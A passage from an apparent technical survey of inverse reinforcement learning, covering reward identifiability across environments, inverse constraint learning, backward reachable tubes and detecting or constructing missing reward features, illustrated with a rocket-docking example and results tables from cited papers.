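Two papers remove the dependence on $T$ in special cases. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) does so for menus with a structure called M-convexity, a discrete counterpart of convexity. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) covers menus defined by whole numbers and linear limits, provided that each has a single best option. Kitaoka counts every departure from the person's choice as a mistake, however small the loss, and proves that the total number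 of mistakes stays finite. The proof needs a set of weights, not necessarily the true ones, under which the person's choice always beats the alternatives by a fixed margin. Such weights always exist for whole-number problems of this kind.

### Changing the environment instead

The designer can also leave the stated reward alone and change the environment. Armstrong's earlier proof shows that moving the station never reveals more than $p\ge 1$, but giving the docking port opening hours can reveal much more. Suppose the station is 35 squares away, so that the rocket can arrive in 11 turns with one acceleration of ±2 or in 12 turns without any, and the port closes after turn 11. If the port reopens at turn 20, the expert waits, which shows that $p\ge 9$. If it reopens only at turn 25, the expert uses the ±2 acceleration despite the discomfort, which shows that $p\le 14$.

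These bounds assume a perfect expert. The main theorems about changing the environment instead assume the partly random expert described earlier, whose policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the unknowns in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 50 numbers, but the policy provides only 40 independent ones because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state.

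Observing a second expert with the same reward but different dynamics, or a different discount factor, can resolve the remaining ambiguity about the reward. For example, watching the expert fly to the station against a steady pull would correct the earlier learner, which mistook a potential for a preference for accelerating.

The second expert helps only if the two environments differ enough. Let $T$ and $\tilde T$ be their transition probabilities and $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ their discount factors. Cao and colleagues require that the equation

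$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

hold for all states and actions only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that one of the experts' policies cannot reveal. The condition therefore means that no change escapes both experts, except adding a constant, and the two policies together fix the reward up to that constant.

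They tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, giving the learner the exact policies. With one expert, whose discount factor was 0.95, the learner reproduced the policy almost perfectly from each of six starting points but got the reward wrong. Adding a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25 reduced the errors about tenfold, and the learner recovered the reward up to a constant.

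Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a rank test that a computer can run. Each action $a$ gives a block with $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ and $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$ side by side, and the blocks for all the actions are stacked into one matrix. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of columns because the constant remains undetermined.

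| Problem | States | Rank needed | Rank found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dynamics, 100 runs | 18 | 35 | 35 in every run | Reward known up to a constant |
| A firm deciding how much to invest | 400 | 799 | 552 | Reward not identified |
| The same firm, with three known features | 400 | 803 | 803 | Reward known exactly |

The last row uses a matrix extended to include the features. The firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and its investment, so a learner given this form has only three weights to find.

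Without the features, the reward cannot be identified, because investment cannot affect how the firm's productivity changes. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state changes independently of the experts' actions. For example, an expert may love or hate rain but cannot change the weather, so the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal that preference.

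Planning may not require fully identifying the reward. In a grid with random wind and 400 states, demonstrations from four experts did not identify the reward, and more experts added no information. But a policy planned with the recovered reward was still optimal under a new wind pattern. Rolland and colleagues show that this kind of transfer works exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not further narrow the set of possible rewards.

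Both papers assume the learner knows the dynamics or can estimate them. Small errors can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a version of the test with a safety margin for estimated dynamics.

### Choosing which environment to show

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to know which environment to use next. In Larian and colleagues' method, a teacher who knows the reward starts by picking environments that rule out different sets of wrong rewards, then picks informative feedback that takes little effort to give within each one. Learners taught this way lost less value in new environments than learners given the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

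In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration, even though it doesn't know the reward. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for each further demonstration in the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts that are still uncertain. After the first phase, its worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. A new environment may also depend on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal, and more demonstrations in the available environments cannot reduce the error from those parts.

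In one experiment, the learner could choose among ten environments, each with 20 states. The table gives the worst loss (multiplied by 100) across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learner chooses after a first cycling phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
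| Environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Expert's policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments were about equally different from one another, nearly all the benefit came from having several of them, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when some were near-duplicates. With only one environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying the policy.

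In a set of 100 random mazes, a learner that chose which mazes to see demonstrated from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

### What the person has to get right

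These results assume that $\theta_\star$ stays the same across tasks. Suppose the passenger on an urgent flight has agreed to a rough ride, so the pilot's penalty for discomfort is only 5 on that flight. At 16 per turn, the pilot then takes nine turns, and the learner concludes that $p\le 8$. The trip at 14 per turn showed that $p\ge 9.3$, so no single value fits both. A learner that compares the two flights can tell that something is wrong, but one that has seen only the urgent flight can't. The ellipsoid algorithm doesn't check for such contradictions.

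The stated reward also has to be right in every task. If the pilot's actual penalty for a turn is always half of what the designer stated, the learner's estimate of $p$ will be twice the true value.

The person must also demonstrate good behaviour, because one poor demonstration can make the ellipsoid algorithm discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains $\theta_\star$. More recent methods tolerate some error. Sakaue and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $d\log T+\sqrt{\Delta_T\,d\log T}$, where $\Delta_T$ is the total value lost through the person's errors. Quadrupling this loss only doubles the second term. In Villin and colleagues' method, the extra loss is proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of optimal.

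Finally, the person has to notice poor policies. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy the person cannot recognise as poor shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems reasonable for matters of taste, but less so for damage that appears only later, such as wear on the rocket's engine. The ellipsoid algorithm doesn't update its estimate when the person is silent, so an overlooked error doesn't distort the estimate, but the learner can repeat the error indefinitely.

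Judging a whole policy is also demanding, so in another version, Amin and colleagues let the learner act while the person checks each action. When the person spots a bad action, they demonstrate what to do from that state, since a demonstration from the start might never reach it. A single demonstration is noisy, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before each cut, which raises the bound on mistakes by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$. These mistakes are actions the learner has already taken. The bound counts them all equally, so an acceleration that kills the passenger counts the same as an action that loses only slightly more than $\varepsilon$ in value.

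## What if the omitted part is a prohibition?

The expert's gentle 12-turn trip fits a penalty for accelerations of ±2 and a rule against them equally well. If the value of time rises to 16 per turn, an expert with a penalty of 10 switches to the rougher 10-turn trip, while an expert who obeys a rule still takes 12 turns. A learner that mistakes the rule for a penalty may therefore break it when the reward changes.

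Inverse constraint learning infers such rules. The learner knows the reward and looks for ways in which the expert could have earned more of it but didn't. The usual model gives each state and action a cost $c(s,a)$ and limits the total:

$$E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \text{budget}$$

If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the limit is a flat ban, or hard constraint. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which allows some violations.

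### Finding the most likely rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the rules that make the demonstrations most probable. Each candidate rule bans one state, one action or one feature. The expert acts partly at random, and a trajectory $\xi$ that obeys the set of rules $C$ has probability

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

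Here $R(\xi)$ is the stated return, $\beta$ measures how closely the expert follows the reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all trajectories that obey the rules $C$. Trajectories that break a rule have probability zero. A new rule doesn't change the return of a demonstration, so it can make the demonstration more probable only by reducing $Z$. The best rule is therefore the one that excludes the trajectories with the most total probability under the current model while still allowing every demonstration.

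The algorithm adds one rule at a time:

1. Work out how an expert would behave under the stated reward and the rules found so far.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that a trajectory includes the banned item at least once.
3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates.
4. Add the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
5. Stop when a new rule barely improves the match between the predicted trajectories and the demonstrations, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are).

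In the rocket example, suppose the pilot is nearly perfect and each candidate bans one acceleration. The learner predicts one of the sixteen nine-turn trips. All sixteen include both +2 and −2, so the two bans tie, and the learner might ban +2 first. The fastest remaining trips take 11 turns and all include −2, so the learner bans −2 next. The fastest trip is now the gentle one, which matches the demonstration, so the algorithm stops.

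Adding rules greedily can miss the best combination, but the loss is limited. After two rounds, the rules exclude at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would exclude. However many rounds follow, they always exclude at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would. The formula for $P$ is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, a move the demonstrators would rarely have made anyway because the goal was to the right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, many of the inferred constraints were false.

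Another experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The learner first inferred a reward from people crossing the empty space, then looked for forbidden cells, each one foot square. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but those made the others unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three cells elsewhere.

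A single violation in the data rules out the correct constraint. If one pilot in a thousand accelerates by 2, the learner can no longer infer that this acceleration is prohibited.

### From grids to robots

Checking candidates one at a time is impossible when states and actions are continuous. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replace the list of candidates with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that outputs values near 1 for allowed actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. The learner first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while almost never taking actions the network marks as forbidden. It then adjusts the network to raise $\zeta$ on the expert's behaviour and lower it on the policy's, and repeats both steps. An extra term in the objective pulls $\zeta$ towards 1, which favours constraints that forbid less. The learner can practise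 in a simulator and doesn't need to know the transition rule.

In one test, an agent gets a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a golden tile on a track. The designer wants it to do laps, but moving back and forth over one tile earns more, as circling did for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. With a constraint learned from experts who did laps, the agent matched the experts. The method also worked on two simulated robots, one with a state described by 113 numbers. Both could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the true constraint stopped them from going far backwards.

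Anwar and colleagues then transferred the constraint from the four-legged robot to a simple point-shaped robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both learned to obey it and matched expert performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than they would have by ignoring constraints.

### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

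If the learner can ban any set of states and actions, the bans that best fit the demonstrations cover everything the expert didn't do, because each ban removes alternatives and so makes the demonstrations more probable. Scobee and Sastry point this out, and limit the problem by adding bans one at a time and stopping early.

In the rocket example, the expert accelerates or brakes by 1 on every turn of the 36-square trip and never coasts, so a ban on coasting fits the demonstration. If the station is then 35 squares away, a gentle trip takes 14 turns under this ban, instead of 12 with coasting. A learner that bans every combination of position and velocity the expert didn't visit can't dock at all, because the expert never came to rest 35 squares from the start.

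Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the same problem in methods that train a partly random policy. Such a policy occasionally visits every state it can reach, so banning every state the expert avoided distinguishes the policy from the expert most sharply. They contrast their approach with that of David Lindner and colleagues, who deliberately treat unseen behaviour as unsafe and let the learner mix only policies that experts have demonstrated. Lindner's learner doesn't need to know the experts' rewards, but it may do very badly on a new task.

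### Learning one rule from several tasks

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. They start with one task and set up a game between a policy and a constraint:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)$$

$J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. In each round, the learner finds the highest-reward policy that violates the current constraint no more than the expert does, by raising the multiplier $\lambda$ whenever the policy violates the constraint too much. It then picks a new constraint that most heavily penalises the policies found so far relative to the expert.

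Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found over successive rounds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. This safety gap shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, and in a test with noise added to the expert's actions, the learner earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. But the theorem covers only the task in the demonstrations, so the learned constraint can still forbid too much in other tasks.

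With several tasks, the learner trains one policy per task and chooses a single constraint for all of them. It considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. In the rocket example, a second demonstration over 35 squares includes coasting, so the learner rules out the ban on coasting. The learner has to know the reward for each task, which is harder when experts have mixed objectives. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* studies that case.

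The condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, or 70,000 for the rocket. Each expert must give up some reward because of the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Each must also take every action at least occasionally. An expert who obeys a flat ban can't take the banned actions, so the condition can hold only for limits on total cost, where safe behaviour at one time offsets costly behaviour at another.

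Kim and colleagues regard exact identification as too strong a goal and give a second, statistical guarantee. Suppose tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, each lasts $T$ steps, and the learner chooses among $N$ possible constraints. Then a number of tasks of order

$$\frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

is enough, with probability $1-\delta$, for the learner to perform nearly as well and as safely as the experts on new tasks. Both shortfalls are at most a small multiple of $\epsilon T$, plus a term for safety that shrinks with more rounds. This holds only on average, so the learner can still break the rule badly on a rare task.

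In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze whose walls it can walk through for a penalty. Ten demonstrations lead to ten goals along the right-hand edge. The table compares the learned walls with the real ones on a 10×10 map, which has 64 open cells.

| Source of the learned walls | Open cells marked as walls | Goal cells marked as walls |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
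| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 16 | 6 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, keeping every wall found | 33 | 10 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 0 | 0 |

Combining the separate results doesn't work because when few experts cross an open cell, most of the learners wrongly infer that it is forbidden. When the tasks share one constraint, a single expert crossing a cell is evidence that the cell is open.

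### Would a penalty do?

The game already turns the constraint into a penalty, $\lambda c$, while the policy is training. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask why the learner should find $\lambda$ and $c$ separately. If multiplying any allowed cost function by a positive number gives another allowed one, then every product $\lambda c$ is itself an allowed cost. The learner can drop $\lambda$ and solve

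$$\max_c\;\min_\pi\;J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c)$$

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a correction added to a known reward. The correction is similar to those learned from preferences, except that it is learned from demonstrations.

Hugessen and colleagues compared the two forms on five simulated robots. Averaged across the robots, the simple form broke the constraint in fewer episodes than Anwar and colleagues' method and earned at least as much reward before the first violation. With a few modifications, it earned significantly more. The most useful modification discouraged assigning any cost to the expert's behaviour. The simple form also worked with faulty demonstrations, and on one robot violations stayed near zero even when 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint.

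The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing $\lambda$, because the two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies. Results varied a lot between runs on individual robots. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that the simple form can compete, but don't claim it is always better.

A follow-up blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, tests the method on a small driving robot. The stated reward covers speed, and the learner infers from demonstrations that it should stay in the right-hand lane. In simulation, a hand-written reward for the whole task and a reward inferred from scratch produced robots that kept to the lane but barely moved. The robot with the speed reward and the learned correction drove well. On a large loop, it spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a robot trained on speed alone, though less than the two that barely moved. It also managed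 a few turns on a real track.

### When a new reward outweighs the penalty

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two forms in theory. They call the simple form inverse reward correction. For each form, they bound the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set to within $\varepsilon$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions:

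| Form | Upper bound on samples, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|
| Reward correction | $\dfrac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Explicit constraint | $\dfrac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$ |

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\sigma$ depends on the rewards, the costs and the discount factor. Ignoring $\sigma$ and the constants, the bound for a correction is smaller than the bound for a constraint by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$. These are upper bounds, so learning a constraint may not take 100 times as many samples.

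The learner uses the extra samples to find which of the avoided actions would have earned more than the expert's own. It needs to ban only those. This avoids the blanket caution of the earlier methods, but it can make the inferred rule patchy. Suppose the true rule bans accelerations of ±2 everywhere. From rest 36 squares away, accelerating by 2 once and then flying like the expert still takes 12 turns, so the learner has no reason to ban that acceleration, but from 35 squares away it saves a turn, so the learner bans it there.

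A reward correction takes fewer samples to learn but may not keep the learner safe in a new environment. In Yue and colleagues' example, one path goes through a forbidden state and another avoids it. The expert takes the safe path even though its reward is lower. The learner fits this choice with a correction of $-1-\beta$ for the forbidden state, where $\beta$ is a small positive number (0.1 in the table).

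| | Forbidden path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Original reward with the correction of −1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| New reward | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| New reward with the same correction | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The correction makes the safe path better by 0.1 under the original reward. Lowering the safe path's reward by 0.1 and raising the forbidden path's by 0.1 then makes the forbidden path better. A ban on the forbidden state would have kept the learner on the safe path under both the original and the changed rewards.

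They also work through a grid in which the shortest route to a reward of 10 crosses a forbidden cell. With a discount factor of 0.7, the direct route is worth 4.9 at the point where the routes divide, and the detour is worth 2.4. A penalty of 3 lowers the direct route to 1.9, so the learner takes the detour. In the new environment, the reward is 20 and some moves can go wrong. The direct route is then worth 6.8 after the penalty and the detour about 4.0, so the learner crosses the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have had the same effect, since the detour would then be worth only 4.8.

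A penalty of 100 would also have fitted the demonstrations and would still work in the new grid. As with the rocket, the demonstrations set no upper limit on the penalty. Yue and colleagues therefore show that *some* corrections that fit the expert become unsafe. By contrast, *every* hard constraint that fits the expert stays safe for actions that would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old and the new environment. Soft constraints lose this guarantee because a learner can offset a violation with lower costs elsewhere.

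The experiments used four grids. In the original versions, the correction took less training than the learned constraint to match the expert. The new versions raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made random moves twice as common. In these, the correction led the agent into forbidden cells, while the learned constraint kept it out and let it earn nearly as much as the expert.

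Hugessen and colleagues offer a way to keep the advantages of both forms. They argue that a learned correction differs from a learned constraint only in scale, so a designer can learn it as a penalty and then use it as a constraint. The learner would find a new multiplier $\lambda$ for each task, and a higher reward would lead to a higher multiplier. Yue and colleagues' grid experiments don't test this proposal, because they carry the correction over at its original size. The proposal should work if the learned cost is zero for everything that is allowed. If the cost also includes small errors on allowed actions, raising $\lambda$ will magnify them, and the learner will be too cautious again.

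### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even a perfectly learned ban may cover more than the experts meant to avoid. Suppose a wall stands just beyond the station, and the experts' rockets can accelerate or brake by only 1 per step. At velocity 6, such a rocket needs 21 squares to stop. A careful expert is never at velocity 6 with only 20 squares left before the wall, so the learner bans that combination, even though the rocket hasn't hit anything yet.

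*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens in general. In control theory, the failure set contains the states where failure has already happened, and the backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable. An expert who avoids failure must also avoid the whole tube, so banning either set leads to the same best policies. Demonstrations by safe experts therefore can't reveal which set was banned.

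Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' method recovers the tube exactly. This version compares how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state, and bans the states that only the learner visits. The proof assumes that the expert acts randomly enough to visit every safe state eventually. Demonstrations of many tasks can provide the same coverage.

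Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. For an agile car, the learned constraint nearly matched the obstacle. For a car with weaker steering and speed control, it also covered positions and headings from which the car could no longer turn away. In both cases it resembled the tube that a standard solver computed. They suggest that earlier studies missed the difference because they mostly used agile systems.

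The tube depends on the dynamics, so a constraint learned on one machine may not suit another. A rocket that can brake by 2 per turn needs only 12 squares to stop from velocity 6. Under the rule learned from the weaker rockets, its fastest trip to the station takes 11 turns, although it could safely take 9. Transferring a constraint from an agile machine to a clumsy one is less of a problem, because the rule then covers little more than the failure set and the clumsy machine can plan its own braking.

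Qadri and colleagues also expect too much caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile machine to a clumsier one. That doesn't seem to follow if the more agile machine can do everything the clumsier one can. Wherever the clumsier machine can stay safe, the more agile one could stay safe by copying it, so the learned rule bans none of those states.

One proposed remedy is to learn a constraint from each of several machines and ban only the states that all of them ban. The banned set will still be at least as large as the tube of the most agile machine. For example, with three rockets that brake by 1, 2 and 3, the learner would still ban velocity 6 whenever fewer than nine squares remain.

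## What if the learner has no feature for what was omitted?

So far, the rocket's learner could penalise or ban accelerations of ±2. Suppose instead that it has only two features, one that equals 1 on every turn and one that equals 1 whenever the rocket is docked. The designer has stated both weights, and the learner has no way to express discomfort. Armstrong works through this case in the second *Goal completion* post, with acceleration capped at ±2.

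### Matching the expert without copying it

This example needs a discount factor, because the feature totals would otherwise be infinite. Every policy has the same total for the first feature, $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the docked feature, the expert's total is $\gamma^{12}+\gamma^{13}+\dots=\gamma^{12}/(1-\gamma)$, while a nine-turn trip's is $\gamma^9/(1-\gamma)$. The stated weights favour only nine-turn trips, so a learner that keeps to them can't match the expert.

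Armstrong therefore lets the learner try the opposite weights as well, which penalise docking. The best policy is then never to dock, and its total for the docked feature is zero. The learner can now match the expert by making one random choice at the start. With probability $q$ it docks as fast as possible, and otherwise it never docks:

$$q\cdot\frac{\gamma^9}{1-\gamma}+(1-q)\cdot 0=\frac{\gamma^{12}}{1-\gamma}\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\gamma^3$$

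The exponent is the three-turn difference between the trips. Armstrong's post counts one turn too many for each trip, which doesn't affect the answer.

At $\gamma=0.9$, this learner rushes to the station 73% of the time and strands the passenger in space the other 27%. Its features and its discounted stated return of −7.2 match the expert's perfectly. But its true return is about −57, compared with the expert's −7.2, if it flies Armstrong's nine-turn trip when it docks and accelerates at random when it doesn't.

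No weights on the two features would make the learner prefer this mixture. A positive weight on docking favours the fast trip, a negative weight favours never docking, and a weight of zero makes all policies equally good.

More demonstrations don't help. Armstrong imagines a "cosmic wind" that gives the rocket a random position and velocity on the first turn, so that the learner sees what the expert does from many states. The expert's average total for the docked feature changes, but it still lies between zero and the total for docking as fast as possible, so some mixture of never docking and docking as fast as possible still matches it.

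The learner has evidence that something is wrong. The expert accelerates or brakes by 1 on every turn, and Armstrong's nine-turn trip never does. Feature matching doesn't use this evidence because it compares only the totals of known features.

### Guessing the missing feature

Armstrong proposes using the difference in actions to find the missing feature:

1. Draw up a fairly short list of candidate features.
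2. Score each candidate by how well it separates the expert's actions from the mixture's.
3. Add the best candidate to the feature list and run inverse reinforcement learning again.
4. Stop if the new policy is close enough to the expert's. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The list could be written by hand, generated by a neural network, or drawn from a prior over likely features. The rocket has the same actions available in every state, so features that depend only on the action are natural candidates. Armstrong picks out three, for accelerations of ±2, +2 and −2. Adding the ±2 feature gives the right behaviour at once, although the demonstration still sets only a lower bound on the penalty. The learner may instead try +2 first, since a single action is a more obvious guess. If so, it plans an 11-turn trip that speeds up gently but brakes hard, and it adds −2 in the next round.

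Without a restricted list of features, the learner can always explain the expert's behavior perfectly. It could use a separate feature for each of the 50,000 state-action pairs, or build one feature that equals 1 exactly where the two policies differ. But such features only describe the demonstrations. If the rocket started somewhere else, they would not discourage the learner from accelerating by 2 in states the expert never visited.

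Even a short list of candidate features can mislead the learner. A feature for accelerations of ±1 completely separates the expert from Armstrong's fast trip, but a feature for ±2 does not, because the fast trip uses ±2 on only eight of its nine turns. A learner that adds the ±1 feature may conclude that the expert enjoys gentle acceleration. If we again ignore discounting, any bonus between 3/8 and 1 for each acceleration of ±1 makes the expert's trip optimal.

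The mistake shows when the station is 35 squares away. The expert still takes 12 turns but coasts on two of them. With a bonus below 3/4, the learner takes the 11-turn trip with one uncomfortable acceleration, which earns as many bonuses as the expert's trip and takes one turn less. With a larger bonus, it takes 14 turns to avoid coasting. No bonus of any size makes the expert's trip optimal, so a demonstration over 35 squares would rule this explanation out.

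Armstrong also suggests showing candidate features to people before adding them, which may bring up issues those people hadn't considered. If very different weights all reproduce the expert's behaviour, the learner probably has too many features for the information available.

### Negative and extreme examples

People can also show the learner what to avoid. Every demonstration already contains many implicit negative examples, namely the actions the expert could have taken but didn't. Armstrong asks what an explicit one adds. People rarely warn against trivial faults, such as driving at 79.99 km/h instead of 80, or against outlandish disasters. A warning therefore suggests that someone might well choose the action, perhaps by accident, and that it is unusually harmful for an action of that kind, though it doesn't show how harmful it is.

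In Armstrong's procedure, the learner adds these bad actions to the mixture's actions when it scores the candidates, so a good feature has to separate the expert's actions from both sets. The learner can also run the procedure without the negative examples and compare the results. If it avoids the bad actions anyway, the examples added little, but Armstrong advises keeping them in case they matter in a new environment.

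Extreme examples, such as the urgent flight described earlier, can show that one feature should be split in two. With the cap raised to ±3, a single penalty for any acceleration above 1 explains the gentle trip, but not why the expert on the urgent flight chose five accelerations of ±2 over two of ±3. The learner therefore needs separate features for discomfort and death.

### Building features from simpler ones

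A learner can also build its own candidate features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, an algorithm that starts with a large collection of simple component features and joins the relevant ones with "and" and "not". This helps when two features together are worse than either alone. For example, a driver may like speed and not mind police cars but dislike speeding near them, and no weighted sum of "fast" and "near police" can express that.

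FIRL was tested on a simulated highway with a lawful driver and an "outlaw" one. The table also includes MMPBoost, an earlier method that resembles Armstrong's procedure. It trains classifiers to distinguish states on the expert's path from states on the best path under the current reward, then adds those classifiers as features.

| Method | Actions mispredicted, lawful | Actions mispredicted, outlaw | Average speed, lawful (expert: 2.41) |
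|---|---|---|---|
| FIRL | 22.9% | 24.2% | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 24.8% | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost, starting from all features | 27.2% | 26.7% | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's feature matching | 38.6% | 39.3% | 1.05 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 41.4% | 1.05 |

Feature matching barely beat the random baseline. Irrelevant features overwhelmed MMPBoost unless it started from a single well-chosen feature. With that start, it matched the lawful driver's average speed but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, and when it learned from the outlaw driver, it often sped near police cars. Levine and colleagues suggest that this is because its classifiers use only two paths, while FIRL uses every state. Armstrong's scoring could have the same weakness if it uses only the demonstrated trips, as the feature for ±1 shows.

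FIRL can also build too many features. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim put a prior on the combinations that favours using few components. In a grid of coloured objects where the true reward depended on two combinations, their method found four features and FIRL found 21. On 500 San Francisco taxi trips, their method predicted 48.7% of each route by distance, compared with 46.9% for the better of two methods that used the component features as given, and 32.9% for always taking the shortest path. The learned features were easy to read, and the largest penalty was for hard left turns.

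These methods still depend on the components that someone supplies. If none of those components describes acceleration, no combination of them will describe discomfort. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that a teacher neglected to demonstrate, but it also assumes that the learner already has a list of candidate features.

### Noticing that no feature fits

A learner should at least be able to tell when its list of features is inadequate. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this that infers how rational the person appears. It models the person much as Scobee and Sastry model the expert, using a number $\beta$ to measure how closely the person's choices follow the reward. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one infers it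 together with the vector of feature weights, whose length is fixed at 1 so that values of $\beta$ are comparable. If $\beta$ is low even with the best weights, the robot concludes that it may lack the relevant feature.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The results varied with what the people had been asked to do:

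- **Avoid the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ and the right weights.
- **Keep the cup away from their body.** The robot had no feature for this. It spread its belief across all the weights, with $\beta$ at its lowest values, as intended.
- **Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting point.** Some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop. For these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.
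- **Keep the cup near the table.** The robot had this feature, but its formula favoured moving straight down at once, and most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration could look poorly explained, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

So a low $\beta$ doesn't always mean a feature is missing, and $\beta$ can be high despite a missing feature if that feature coincides with a known one. More varied demonstrations help with the second problem because some of them will separate the two features.

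The same idea works when a person corrects a moving robot by pushing it. The robot computes the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much harder, the person was probably trying to change something else. In a study with 12 participants, a robot that estimated $\beta$ did significantly better than one with a fixed $\beta$ when people corrected a feature the robot lacked. The two did about equally well when the robot had the feature. Estimating $\beta$ helped because the robot ignored corrections it couldn't explain, but it still didn't learn what people wanted.

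### Teaching the feature directly

After detecting the gap, the robot can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020), the person teaches the missing feature before the robot tries to learn its weight. The person gives "feature traces", movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, they hold the robot's arm over the laptop and move it away.

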